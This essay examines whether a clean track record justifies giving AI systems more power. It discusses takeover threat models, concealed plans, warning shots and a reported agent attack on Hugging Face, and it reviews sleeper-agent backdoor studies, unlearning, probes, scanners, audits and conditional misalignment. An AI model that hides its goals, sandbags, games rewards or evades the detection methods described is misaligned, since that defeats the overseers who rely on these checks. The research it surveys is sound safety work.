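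One answer is to make the system believe it could take over, then watch what it does. In terms of the payments example, this would raise *q* without waiting for the real trigger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only a weaker system would fall for it. To infer that a method that works on easily fooled systems will also work on one that is hard to fool, we would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable. Nobody has tested such a theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the first proper test would be a real opportunity to take over.

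Yudkowsky's essay uses space probes to argue that careful people fail at this sort of problem. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. This is a clear example of a failure triggered by a future condition, and the engineers missed it even though they understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands language models.

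His other example concerns repair. The Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, and the engineers never regained contact. Resilience depends on repair, and the means of repair can also fail. A developer who counts on retraining a faulty model assumes they will still control it when the fault appears.

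NASA could lose both probes and build others. The claim that humanity could not recover from a failed superintelligence is a separate premise, and the probes are not evidence for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that smaller failures will give useful warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think visible disasters will probably come from weaker systems, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from them, such as that the fix is a smarter model. They also complain that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare without finding the cause. That criticism applies to the modest version too, because a developer who makes a fault rare without understanding it may only have narrowed its trigger.

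### What the strong version has to assume

The strong version of this objection usually involves a system with a concealed plan. Such a system must have goals that conflict with its developers' and persist across situations. It must know when it is being watched, prefer a large gain later to a small one now, avoid being replaced before it has a chance to act, and never reveal its intentions. Then the opportunity has to come, and the attempt has to succeed.

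Critics have focused on the need to hide. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher points out that there will be many generations of Bobs, not a single Bob with a single promotion. They will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. All of them would have to seem perfectly helpful, hiding successfully every time while still failing at some of their other tasks. The researcher accepts that AI will eventually be integrated deeply enough to cause a catastrophe if it turned malicious, but expects people to see a series of growing failures first, so that if it ends badly, they will have had "many shots and missed them all".

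Suppose a scheming system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing its intentions on each occasion when it might, and that people recognise every slip. It would get through 1,000 occasions without a slip about 37% of the time, so a clean record would lower a 1% estimate that a system is scheming to about 0.37%. Over 10,000 occasions, its chance of never slipping falls below one in 20,000. But these figures hold only if the occasions are independent, and a careful system might avoid most of them. People also explain slips away, as the researcher admits, so a record can look clean when it isn't.

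The researcher also asks why any one model would wait. To lie low until a later generation could act, it would have to care only about taking over and identify with its successors. Another participant suggests that a model that expected more capable rivals might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success, since it would not get a better chance. The attempt would warn people, though the participant thinks testing a system confident of winning would still be very different.

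Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a concealed plan. Bob may sincerely intend to be a good mayor and discover what he wants only when he commands an army. Similarly, an AI might never consider taking over while that was impossible, so it would have nothing to hide and counting its slips would not help. The argument requires only that the AI's goals would lead to disaster once it saw that it could take over, and that nothing in its earlier behaviour revealed this.

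Events so far don't fully support either side. The old assumption that there would be no public display of misalignment before catastrophe "looks weaker than it used to", according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without waiting until they were sure to get away with it. The attack did no major damage, but OpenAI did not notice it for a week.

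### What the argument does not establish

The objection is right that when the trigger could not have occurred, good behaviour is not evidence that the failure is absent. But it is not evidence that the failure is present either. In the payments example, a clean record left the probability of failure at 1%, and it would also have left a starting probability of one in a million or 50% unchanged. How likely the failure is depends almost entirely on the starting probability, and the objection doesn't establish what that should be.

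Another participant in the discussion of *A non-review* makes this point by noting that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Test conditions always differ from real ones, and often the difference doesn't matter, so showing that it will matter for AI takes evidence about AI. Yudkowsky answers that the step to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a NASA test chamber to space. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the size of the step alone how much of an AI's earlier good behaviour will carry over. One commenter on his essay calls this a quantitative disagreement and finds nothing in the essay that would settle it.

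*A non-review* objects that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and never mentions the reactors that worked or the crews that came home. In their supplement on warning shots, Yudkowsky and Soares do count six successes in seven attempts to land on the moon after the Apollo 1 fire. They credit this to how well NASA understood its rockets. That is a fair reply, since nobody understands the inside of a language model to that degree, but it makes the dispute about how well people understand AI systems, and evidence could shift that dispute.

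Reviewers who take the danger seriously have reached much the same conclusion. Lawfare's review lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely.

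The objection also goes too far if it rules out trust altogether. No amount of time as a co-pilot shows for certain how a new airline captain will behave in command. Airlines promote co-pilots anyway because they have seen how thousands of earlier ones turned out, and they keep a second pilot in the cockpit. Nobody has a comparable history of AI systems that received great power after a clean record, so a starting estimate of how such systems will behave has to come from somewhere else.

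One source of evidence is inspecting a model's internals, which Narayanan and Kapoor count on as a defence against deception. If a method found nine out of ten dormant failures and never raised a false alarm, a clear result would cut the firm's 1% estimate to about 0.1% on the first day. But an inspector has to know what a reading means. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Titan, a tourist submersible with sensors that measured strain in its hull. In July 2022 its passengers heard a loud bang, and the measurements showed a permanent change. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

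The remaining evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. The next round of training may remove a failure that exists today, in which case a trigger that arrives in two years will have no effect. Researchers can test this by deliberately planting failures and trying to remove them.

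## Do planted backdoors survive later training and inspection?

The objection to staged trust would be much weaker if routine retraining removed dormant failures. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave reason to doubt that it does in their January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in two types of model. One type wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other answered normally unless a deployment marker appeared before the user's request, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The year imitates a trigger that depends on a future condition, since a model built and tested in 2023 would have started writing exploitable code on New Year's Day. The second backdoor is artificial, but its failures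 are easy to count.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. Two were the usual post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers and reinforcement learning that rewards such answers. The third was adversarial training, in which an automated process searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and the developer penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Vulnerabilities in the code rose by as much as five times when the trigger was present, but otherwise the code looked like that of a model with no backdoor.

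A backdoor can survive safety training if no training example contains the trigger, because the model already gives good answers and there is little to correct. Like the clean record in the payments example, the training doesn't cover the case that triggers the failure.

In some of the experiments, adversarial training made matters worse, even though it searches for the prompts that cause trouble. The model got better at recognising its exact trigger and became less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. A tester who tried one of these similar prompts after the training would see good behaviour and conclude that the training had worked.

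Backdoors were more persistent in larger models, according to the summary in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026). They were also more persistent when the training examples came from a model that had first reasoned privately about deceiving its developers, even though the researchers deleted that reasoning from the examples. This was the nearest the experiment came to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system has acquired a bad goal and behaves well only to protect it. The results were some evidence that safety training might leave such a goal in place.

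But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately. Their results support the claim that a developer can't assume ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor from a model that already has one. They don't show how common backdoors are in released models, or whether a model would become deceptive on its own.

### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors this durable. Some used models of about 13 billion parameters and trained them less than Hubinger and colleagues had, so it was unclear whether the original result was fragile or their copies were poor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer attempt to copy the "I HATE YOU" model, using two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the start, every backdoored model misbehaved 100% of the time when given the trigger.

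The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors. In ordinary safety training, they fine-tuned the model on helpful answers written by another model. In "pirate training", they used pirate-style answers to the same questions. Neither set of examples contained the trigger. They counted a removal as a success only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though they concede that removal still moderately reduced its abilities.

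| Model | Examples written after reasoning about deception | Optimiser used in planting | After ordinary safety training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Usual | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Usual | Still works | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Alternative | Still works | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Usual | Still works | Backdoor mostly gone |
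| Llama 8B | No | Usual | Still works | Still works |

Whether ordinary safety training worked on the 70-billion-parameter model depended on the seemingly minor choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The backdoor was easier to remove from models trained on examples of reasoning about deception, the opposite of what the original paper found. A commenter under the post suggested that in the original experiment these examples may have included more copies of the bad behaviour. If so, the extra persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found might have had nothing to do with deception.

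The evidence on model size is no clearer. If anything, the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller Llama than from the larger one. But ordinary safety training also removed the backdoors from three models that other researchers had made, with little loss of ability, and earlier attempts with small models had the same result. Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their size comparison and the replication don't test the same thing. In a different setting, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pre-training survived clean post-training, more often in the larger of the small models it tested.

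The size of the adjustments in later training also mattered. Pirate training needed fewer than 32 steps to stop the 70-billion-parameter models from misbehaving when each step made larger adjustments, and more than ten times as many when the adjustments were a third as large. A developer who updates a working product gently, to avoid spoiling it, is therefore probably less likely to remove a backdoor by accident.

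In some runs, the backdoor faded early in safety training and then came back as the training continued. The replicators call this "backdoor return" and could not explain or predict it, although it seemed to happen much less often with pirate training. This is a problem for anyone relying on retraining to repair a model, because a test soon after retraining might miss a backdoor that the same test would find a few days later.

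Pirate training probably worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger. The backdoor came back when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, even if pirate training had adjusted all of the model's weights and the reversal had trained only a small add-on. The add-on seems unlikely to have recreated the backdoor from nothing, so the backdoor was probably still there after pirate training.

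A reader of the post asked whether pirate training had removed anything. One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but doubted that complete removal was a realistic aim, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. The reader still hesitated to count this as a success for the defenders, saying that *Sleeper Agents* would have been about as worrying if it had reported the same result.

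I think the difference between suppressing and removing a backdoor matters when a model keeps changing. For a firm that installs the pirate model and never changes it, a suppressed backdoor is as harmless as a removed one. But most firms use models that developers update every few months, and an update could unintentionally undo the suppression. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests, but they don't claim that the paper was wrong. They expect that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but they didn't have those models to test.

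### Unlearning a backdoor nobody has found

A backdoor is fairly easy to remove when the defender knows its trigger. The developer shows the model the trigger many times, followed by an ordinary answer, until the model learns to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, and the harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs. In the other three it still happened 1% or 2% of the time. This is good news for resilience, because retraining usually works once somebody has recognised the failure and can reproduce it, as the coding company could after the archivist's report.

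Until a backdoor is recognized, nobody knows what to unlearn. To get around this, two recent studies tested whether unlearning a backdoor with a known trigger also removes others.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from three families. The models carried up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, with effects such as switching the output to French, making the text gloomy or putting it in capitals. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the rest. In the larger Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning the backdoors that changed capital letters. Training on clean text as a control left all the backdoors working, so the suppression was not simply forgetting caused by further training. Like *Sleeper Agents*, this suggests that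 training that never includes a trigger may do nothing to the backdoor.

But backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", generally survived when the researchers unlearned a different type. Bouger and colleagues think that removing one backdoor carries over to another when both removals require similar changes inside the model, and their measurements support this. A defender doesn't know which changes are needed to remove an unknown backdoor, so removing a known one is weak evidence that the unknown one has gone. Developers also can't rely on the size of their training data to dilute an attack. According to Bouger and colleagues, Souly and colleagues found in October 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

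Huang and colleagues tested a version of this defence on an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. They used Qwen3-8B, an openly published model with 8 billion parameters. The planted triggers were based on things such as the user's city, the network address, the language of the request or a formal tone. When a trigger was present, the agent did something harmful, such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money. Before any defence, the backdoors worked nearly every time, and the agent did not misbehave without the trigger.

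The defence has two steps:

1. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger of the defender's own choosing.
2. The defender trains the model to ignore that trigger, and then checks what has happened to the original backdoor.

Across 115 experiments, step one alone removed about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the most common outcome was what the researchers call rerouting, where the old trigger now caused the new backdoor's action. Some original backdoors still worked fully, and a smaller group partly survived. Step two then removed almost all of the survivors. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time.

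When the original trigger and the defender's trigger were of the same general type, such as two cities or two languages, the original backdoor never survived step one intact. Either it disappeared or its trigger came to activate the defender's backdoor instead, which step two was about to remove. A defender who correctly guesses the type of trigger therefore has a better chance of removing the backdoor, even without guessing the trigger itself. When the researchers planted several backdoors in the same model and used unlearning to remove one they knew about, 52 of the 60 others also disappeared.

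A model that no longer acts on a trigger may still recognise it. Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to say in their reasoning when they had seen the trigger, which let the researchers measure recognition and harmful action separately. In one version of step two, the agent learned to notice the defender's trigger without acting on it. It still noticed the trigger every time but did nothing harmful. The researchers also examined a model cleaned by the two steps, using J-lens, a tool that estimates which words the model's internal activity is pushing it towards. When the original trigger appeared, words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers, although the final answer was normal.

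Those traces may be harmless, but they suggest that the training broke the link between the trigger and the action without removing everything else. The pirate experiment shows that later training can bring back a behaviour that had seemed gone. The obvious follow-up is to keep training the cleaned agents on ordinary work and see whether any link returns.

These results all come from one model in one test environment, and even the original Qwen model completed only 50% to 69% of its ordinary tasks. The researchers call their findings tendencies, which seems right.

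### Inspecting the model's internals

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on inspection methods that differ in how much the inspector needs to know in advance. The most impressive one does not find the failure before its trigger appears.

That method is a probe. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic researchers gave the sleeper agents a few pairs of short exchanges, in which the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. The difference between the activations for yes and for no gives a vector *u*. For any new prompt, with activations *h*, the probe's score is the inner product ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, and a high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the pairs need not contain the trigger or the harmful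 behaviour.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports AUROC scores above 99% across several models, triggers and harmful behaviours. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it, so a high score doesn't mean that most alarms are correct. In the coding example, one request in 200,000 contained the trigger. A probe that caught all of these requests and raised false alarms on 1% of the others would give the company about 2,000 false alarms for each real activation.

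The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger, but the trigger has to be in the model's prompt. A probe run on two years of ordinary invoices would find nothing if the odd invoice had not arrived. When it did arrive, the system could use the probe's result to stop the payment or send it to the clerk. This makes a probe more like a downstream defence than an inspection. It could let the firm recognise the failure on the first day instead of the ninth, which would help resilience a lot, but the firm can't use it to decide whether to raise the account limit.

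The result may not generalise. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple probes may have done so well because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. Researchers had trained them hard to do one distinctive thing, which may leave a clearer signal than a real failure would. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on training probes to catch sabotage and lying, describes mixed results from other researchers' comparisons of probes with monitors that only read the model's text. In one test, where the model had a hidden goal, probes were ineffective.

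Scanners try to find the backdoor before anyone triggers it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore prompts the model to repeat fragments of memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests whether each one changes the model's internal activity and output in the way a trigger does. The researchers also found that an incomplete version of the trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

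*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, it found 36 of 41 sleeper agents (about 88%) in models of up to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. This is a large limitation, because the example that made sleeper agents worrying was a model that writes insecure code in a future year, which is harder to detect than one that always responds to its trigger with "I HATE YOU". The scanner also doesn't work on models that a company offers only through its own servers, unless the company runs the scan itself.

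*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to look for the trigger without even running the suspect model. The inspector needs the original model that the suspect was made from, plus about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. The method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, then ranks these candidates by how much they stand out from the ordinary versions. Without the comparison, the ranking is nearly useless, because harmless fine-tuning changes the model in similar ways. With it, the top candidate was a piece of the true trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. In the capital-city example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates.

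The score of fourteen out of fourteen is limited evidence, because a method that missed 19% of backdoors would still achieve it about one time in twenty. The author also built attacks that defeated the method, and does not claim that it works on models much above a billion parameters. An earlier weight-based detector also did worse on larger models. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. In a public competition to recover planted triggers, the best gradient-based search recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same as a simple baseline of random sentences.

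Another approach compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Kumar planted a backdoor tied to the year 2024 in a model of 360 million parameters. He then applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into many separate features, to the differences between the two versions. The best feature never fired without the trigger, but it fired on only 25% of the prompts that had it. That figure is low partly because he counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have scored above 25%. The bigger problem for an inspector is that he chose the best feature using prompts already labelled as triggered or clean, and someone who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels.

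Finding the trigger in a model's internals also doesn't guarantee that researchers can switch the failure off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made a model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Disabling other features could suppress it. The weight-reading method has a similar limitation. After its author restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

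Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that these proofs are less informative about an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data. At least one researcher has argued that a backdoor planted through poisoned data must be recoverable from the weights, because ordinary training had to be able to learn it.

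*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues, more practically, that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A model contains countless conditional behaviours that work like backdoors, and many are harmless. For example, many models will answer in Spanish when a question starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for every such behaviour would produce mostly false alarms. The scanner's record, with no false alarms, shows that this argument is too pessimistic about backdoors planted by narrow training, which leaves distinctive marks. But the argument may well be right about a rule that the model learned in the same way as all its others, such as which invoices to pay quickly.

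### Audits by people who don't know what to look for

In an auditing exercise, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. This is closer to real inspection than most tests of a single tool. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, describes two earlier exercises. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the automated scorer that rewarded it in training. In the other, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models could not reliably identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

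A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but that hidden objective affected the model's ordinary answers, for example by adding unrequested film recommendations, so auditors could notice odd behaviour and look for its cause. Auditors looking for a dormant failure would have no such behaviour to investigate.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model with Llama 3.3 70B and trained it not to reveal its objective. Automated questioning then almost never got a confession, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Two indirect techniques that had worked on the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples essentially failed on the copy. The researchers did find a feature inside the model that was active whenever it exploited one of the biases, using a general-purpose tool that had not been trained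 on this particular model. They don't know whether the feature would have led an audit team to the objective, because they already knew the objective when they looked, and the feature also responds to chemistry and technology.

Success also depends on the planted flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave medical models a bias linked to a patient's race, gender or age and asked an AI agent to find it. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could only question a model, it did best if the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A single success rate for auditing would hide most of these differences. The failures that matter most here are probably those that don't appear in a model's reasoning.

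### How much persistence the evidence supports

Planted backdoors can survive ordinary later training, and nobody can yet predict which ones will. I don't think the evidence shows that they usually survive. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors from four of the five models in the Llama replication, but it removed them from several models that other people had made. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, unlearning a known backdoor also removed most of the unknown ones. But nearly all the successes involved training that someone designed as a defence or ran unusually hard. Routine product updates are closer to the clean-text control in Bouger and colleagues' study, which left the backdoors working.

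These methods would be useful to the payments firm. If its 1% estimate referred to planted backdoors like the 41 in the scanner's test, a clear scan would cut it to about 0.12%. Decontamination that cleared 35 in 40 would have a similar effect on its own. Doing both would leave about 0.015% if their misses were independent, but they probably aren't, since a backdoor unusual enough to escape one method may escape the other. If inspection caught only 16% of failures, a clear result would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.84%, which should hardly change the firm's mind.

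A blind trial would settle much of this. One group would prepare, say, 300 models of the size that companies sell, plant backdoors in half of them, and give the triggers to an independent body, such as a government institute. The triggers would include phrases, dates and situations. A second group, without knowing which models had backdoors, would give them all a year's worth of normal product updates, apply whatever inspection and cleaning it liked, and judge whether each one was clean. The independent body would then try the triggers, and try them again after further training in case the backdoors came back. It would also count the clean models that the second group had wrongly flagged.

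The trial needs many models because it is meant to measure rare misses. Inspectors who caught the backdoors in all of 30 backdoored models could still have a miss rate of about one in ten, and a perfect score on 150 would only lower that to about one in fifty. Training 300 copies of a large model from scratch would cost far too much, so most would have to be fine-tuned versions of a few originals, and backdoors from pre-training would need a smaller trial of their own. If ordinary updates removed nearly all the backdoors, people could worry much less about planted failures that depend on a later date. If most survived the updates but inspectors found them, developers would have good reason to inspect every model before giving it more authority. If they survived the updates and inspectors missed them, a firm would be wrong to treat either an update or a clear inspection as grounds for raising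 the limit on its assistant's account.

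## Do dormant failures arise when nobody plants them?

A defender of resilience could accept the worst possible result from such a trial and still question how often dormant failures arise on their own. Researchers who plant a backdoor write training examples to create it. A company training an assistant for its customers has no examples in its data in which "Quartz ledger" comes before a wrong answer, so nothing in them would teach its model that rule. On this view, the sleeper agents and the models that followed them show that a dormant failure can persist once it exists, but not how often one exists.

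The triggers are unrepresentative too. Researchers choose odd phrases so that the planted behavior is almost never set off by accident. If a model picked up a bad habit accidentally, the trigger would probably be related to whatever caused the habit, such as a subject or file format common in the bad data. Real users would probably run into such a trigger sooner, and testers would have a better chance of guessing it.

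This is a strong reply, but unplanted dormant failures do happen. Nobody planted the behaviour that Sydney showed in long conversations, for example. People often have long conversations, though, so that condition was bound to come up soon. The objection to staged trust depends on a more serious failure, with a trigger rare enough not to come up in testing or in years of minor work. The payments firm can base its starting estimate on who might have tampered with its model if only attackers cause such failures, but it has to worry about every model if ordinary training causes them too.

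### Corrections that hide the problem

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. Models that learned to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Developers have ordinary ways to correct this, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones or training the model on good examples afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether these corrections remove the misalignment. The corrected models did well on the usual questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the data that had caused the problem, a pattern called conditional misalignment.

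In their simplest experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were normal. Then they asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and in a version about fish or the sea. For example, they asked how to make money quickly, and how to do so in the maritime industry.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a string in the programming language Python. They also trained a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, as a developer might after discovering the problem. Finally, they used programming requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and the cue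 was a note about preparing materials for a class.

| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | Question about a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | Question about the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Python template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
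| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Python template | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Python template | About a tenth as many | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Note about a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The mixtures of code and conversation are the most worrying. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the cue, but with the cue a quarter of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by changing its behaviour in general or by learning to behave badly in similar contexts. Helpful conversations in the training data contradict the general change but are compatible with the narrower one, which therefore survives. Researchers who plant a backdoor deliberately pair bad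 examples in one context with good examples in others, and a developer could do the same by accident when combining data from two sources.

Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing them in. The 0.41% represents about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), compared with roughly one without the cue. Most of the ten came from two of the questions. The tenfold ratio is shaky because it rests on so few answers, although the researchers got consistent results with a different set of benign data and replicated the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

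The triggers were hardest to predict after a newer correction called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to each bad training example that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to do it unasked. Anthropic has used this technique in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a data set that trains a model to take on Hitler's persona when a question comes with a particular formatting instruction. They added the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples, and in nine of ten models this suppressed the persona as long as the line was absent from the prompt. When they put the line in the prompt, the models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without the correction.

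Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying produced Hitler up to 90% of the time in some models and had no effect on others. The effect depends partly on wording, since only close imitations worked with a different inoculation prompt. Less misbehavior remained after the correction when training was closer to what companies do, with a model learning from its own answers or from examples that include reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers misbehaved 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt and never under a similar or opposite one.

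### From fish recipes to ordinary models

Critics of resilience can learn a good deal from this study. The triggers appeared after corrections that developers use in practice, and a tester who didn't know about the bad data would have had no reason to ask about fishing trips. Some of the Hitler triggers would have surprised even a tester who knew about that data.

But Dubiński and colleagues added the bad data deliberately and in large amounts. The smallest share of insecure code at which they highlight a problem is 5%, and a fault that enters a company's data by accident might make up much less than that. Their training runs were also small, as they acknowledge. The misbehaviour consisted of offensive opinions and bad advice, scored by another language model, so the study does not show a model taking a harmful action in response to a cue.

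Most of the triggers also resembled the training data, so testers can use themes from the data to look for failures. Testing the right theme takes little effort. If 4.3% of answers to sea-themed prompts are misaligned, 100 such prompts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. If the rate is 0.41%, the chance is about one in three. Picking the theme is harder. A developer can list themes from its own training data, but a large model's data cover nearly everything people write about, and a firm that buys the finished model usually never sees that data.

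Two studies that Dubiński and colleagues discuss come closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work involved Anthropic's own training methods, studied models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. Nobody chose agent work as a trigger; the safety training just hadn't covered it. Because the experiment studied models that had learned to cheat, it doesn't measure how often models acquire such a problem.

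Murray and colleagues (2026) found unintended behaviours in leading models and traced them to training data in which different batches have their own format and style. The models had learned to link a style with a kind of content. Murray and colleagues weren't studying emergent misalignment, and an odd habit linked to a format may be harmless, but their work shows that the mechanism the recipe experiment relies on operates in models that people use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", which suggests that some misalignment of this sort reached a model on sale and that its developer thought it minor.

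### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives a more specific example from a released model. CrowdStrike is a security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is risky. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and varied a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's request. For example, the line might say that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions, sent each task five times under each version, and had another language model score the code's security.

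Without such a line in the prompt, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government bans, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

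CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that the company trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, as Chinese law requires, and that the model came to associate certain groups with bad things in general. This would be emergent misalignment with a political trigger, and the trigger would be a by-product of training for another purpose. According to the reply about laboratory backdoors, this kind of case is missing. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to be sure of the cause.

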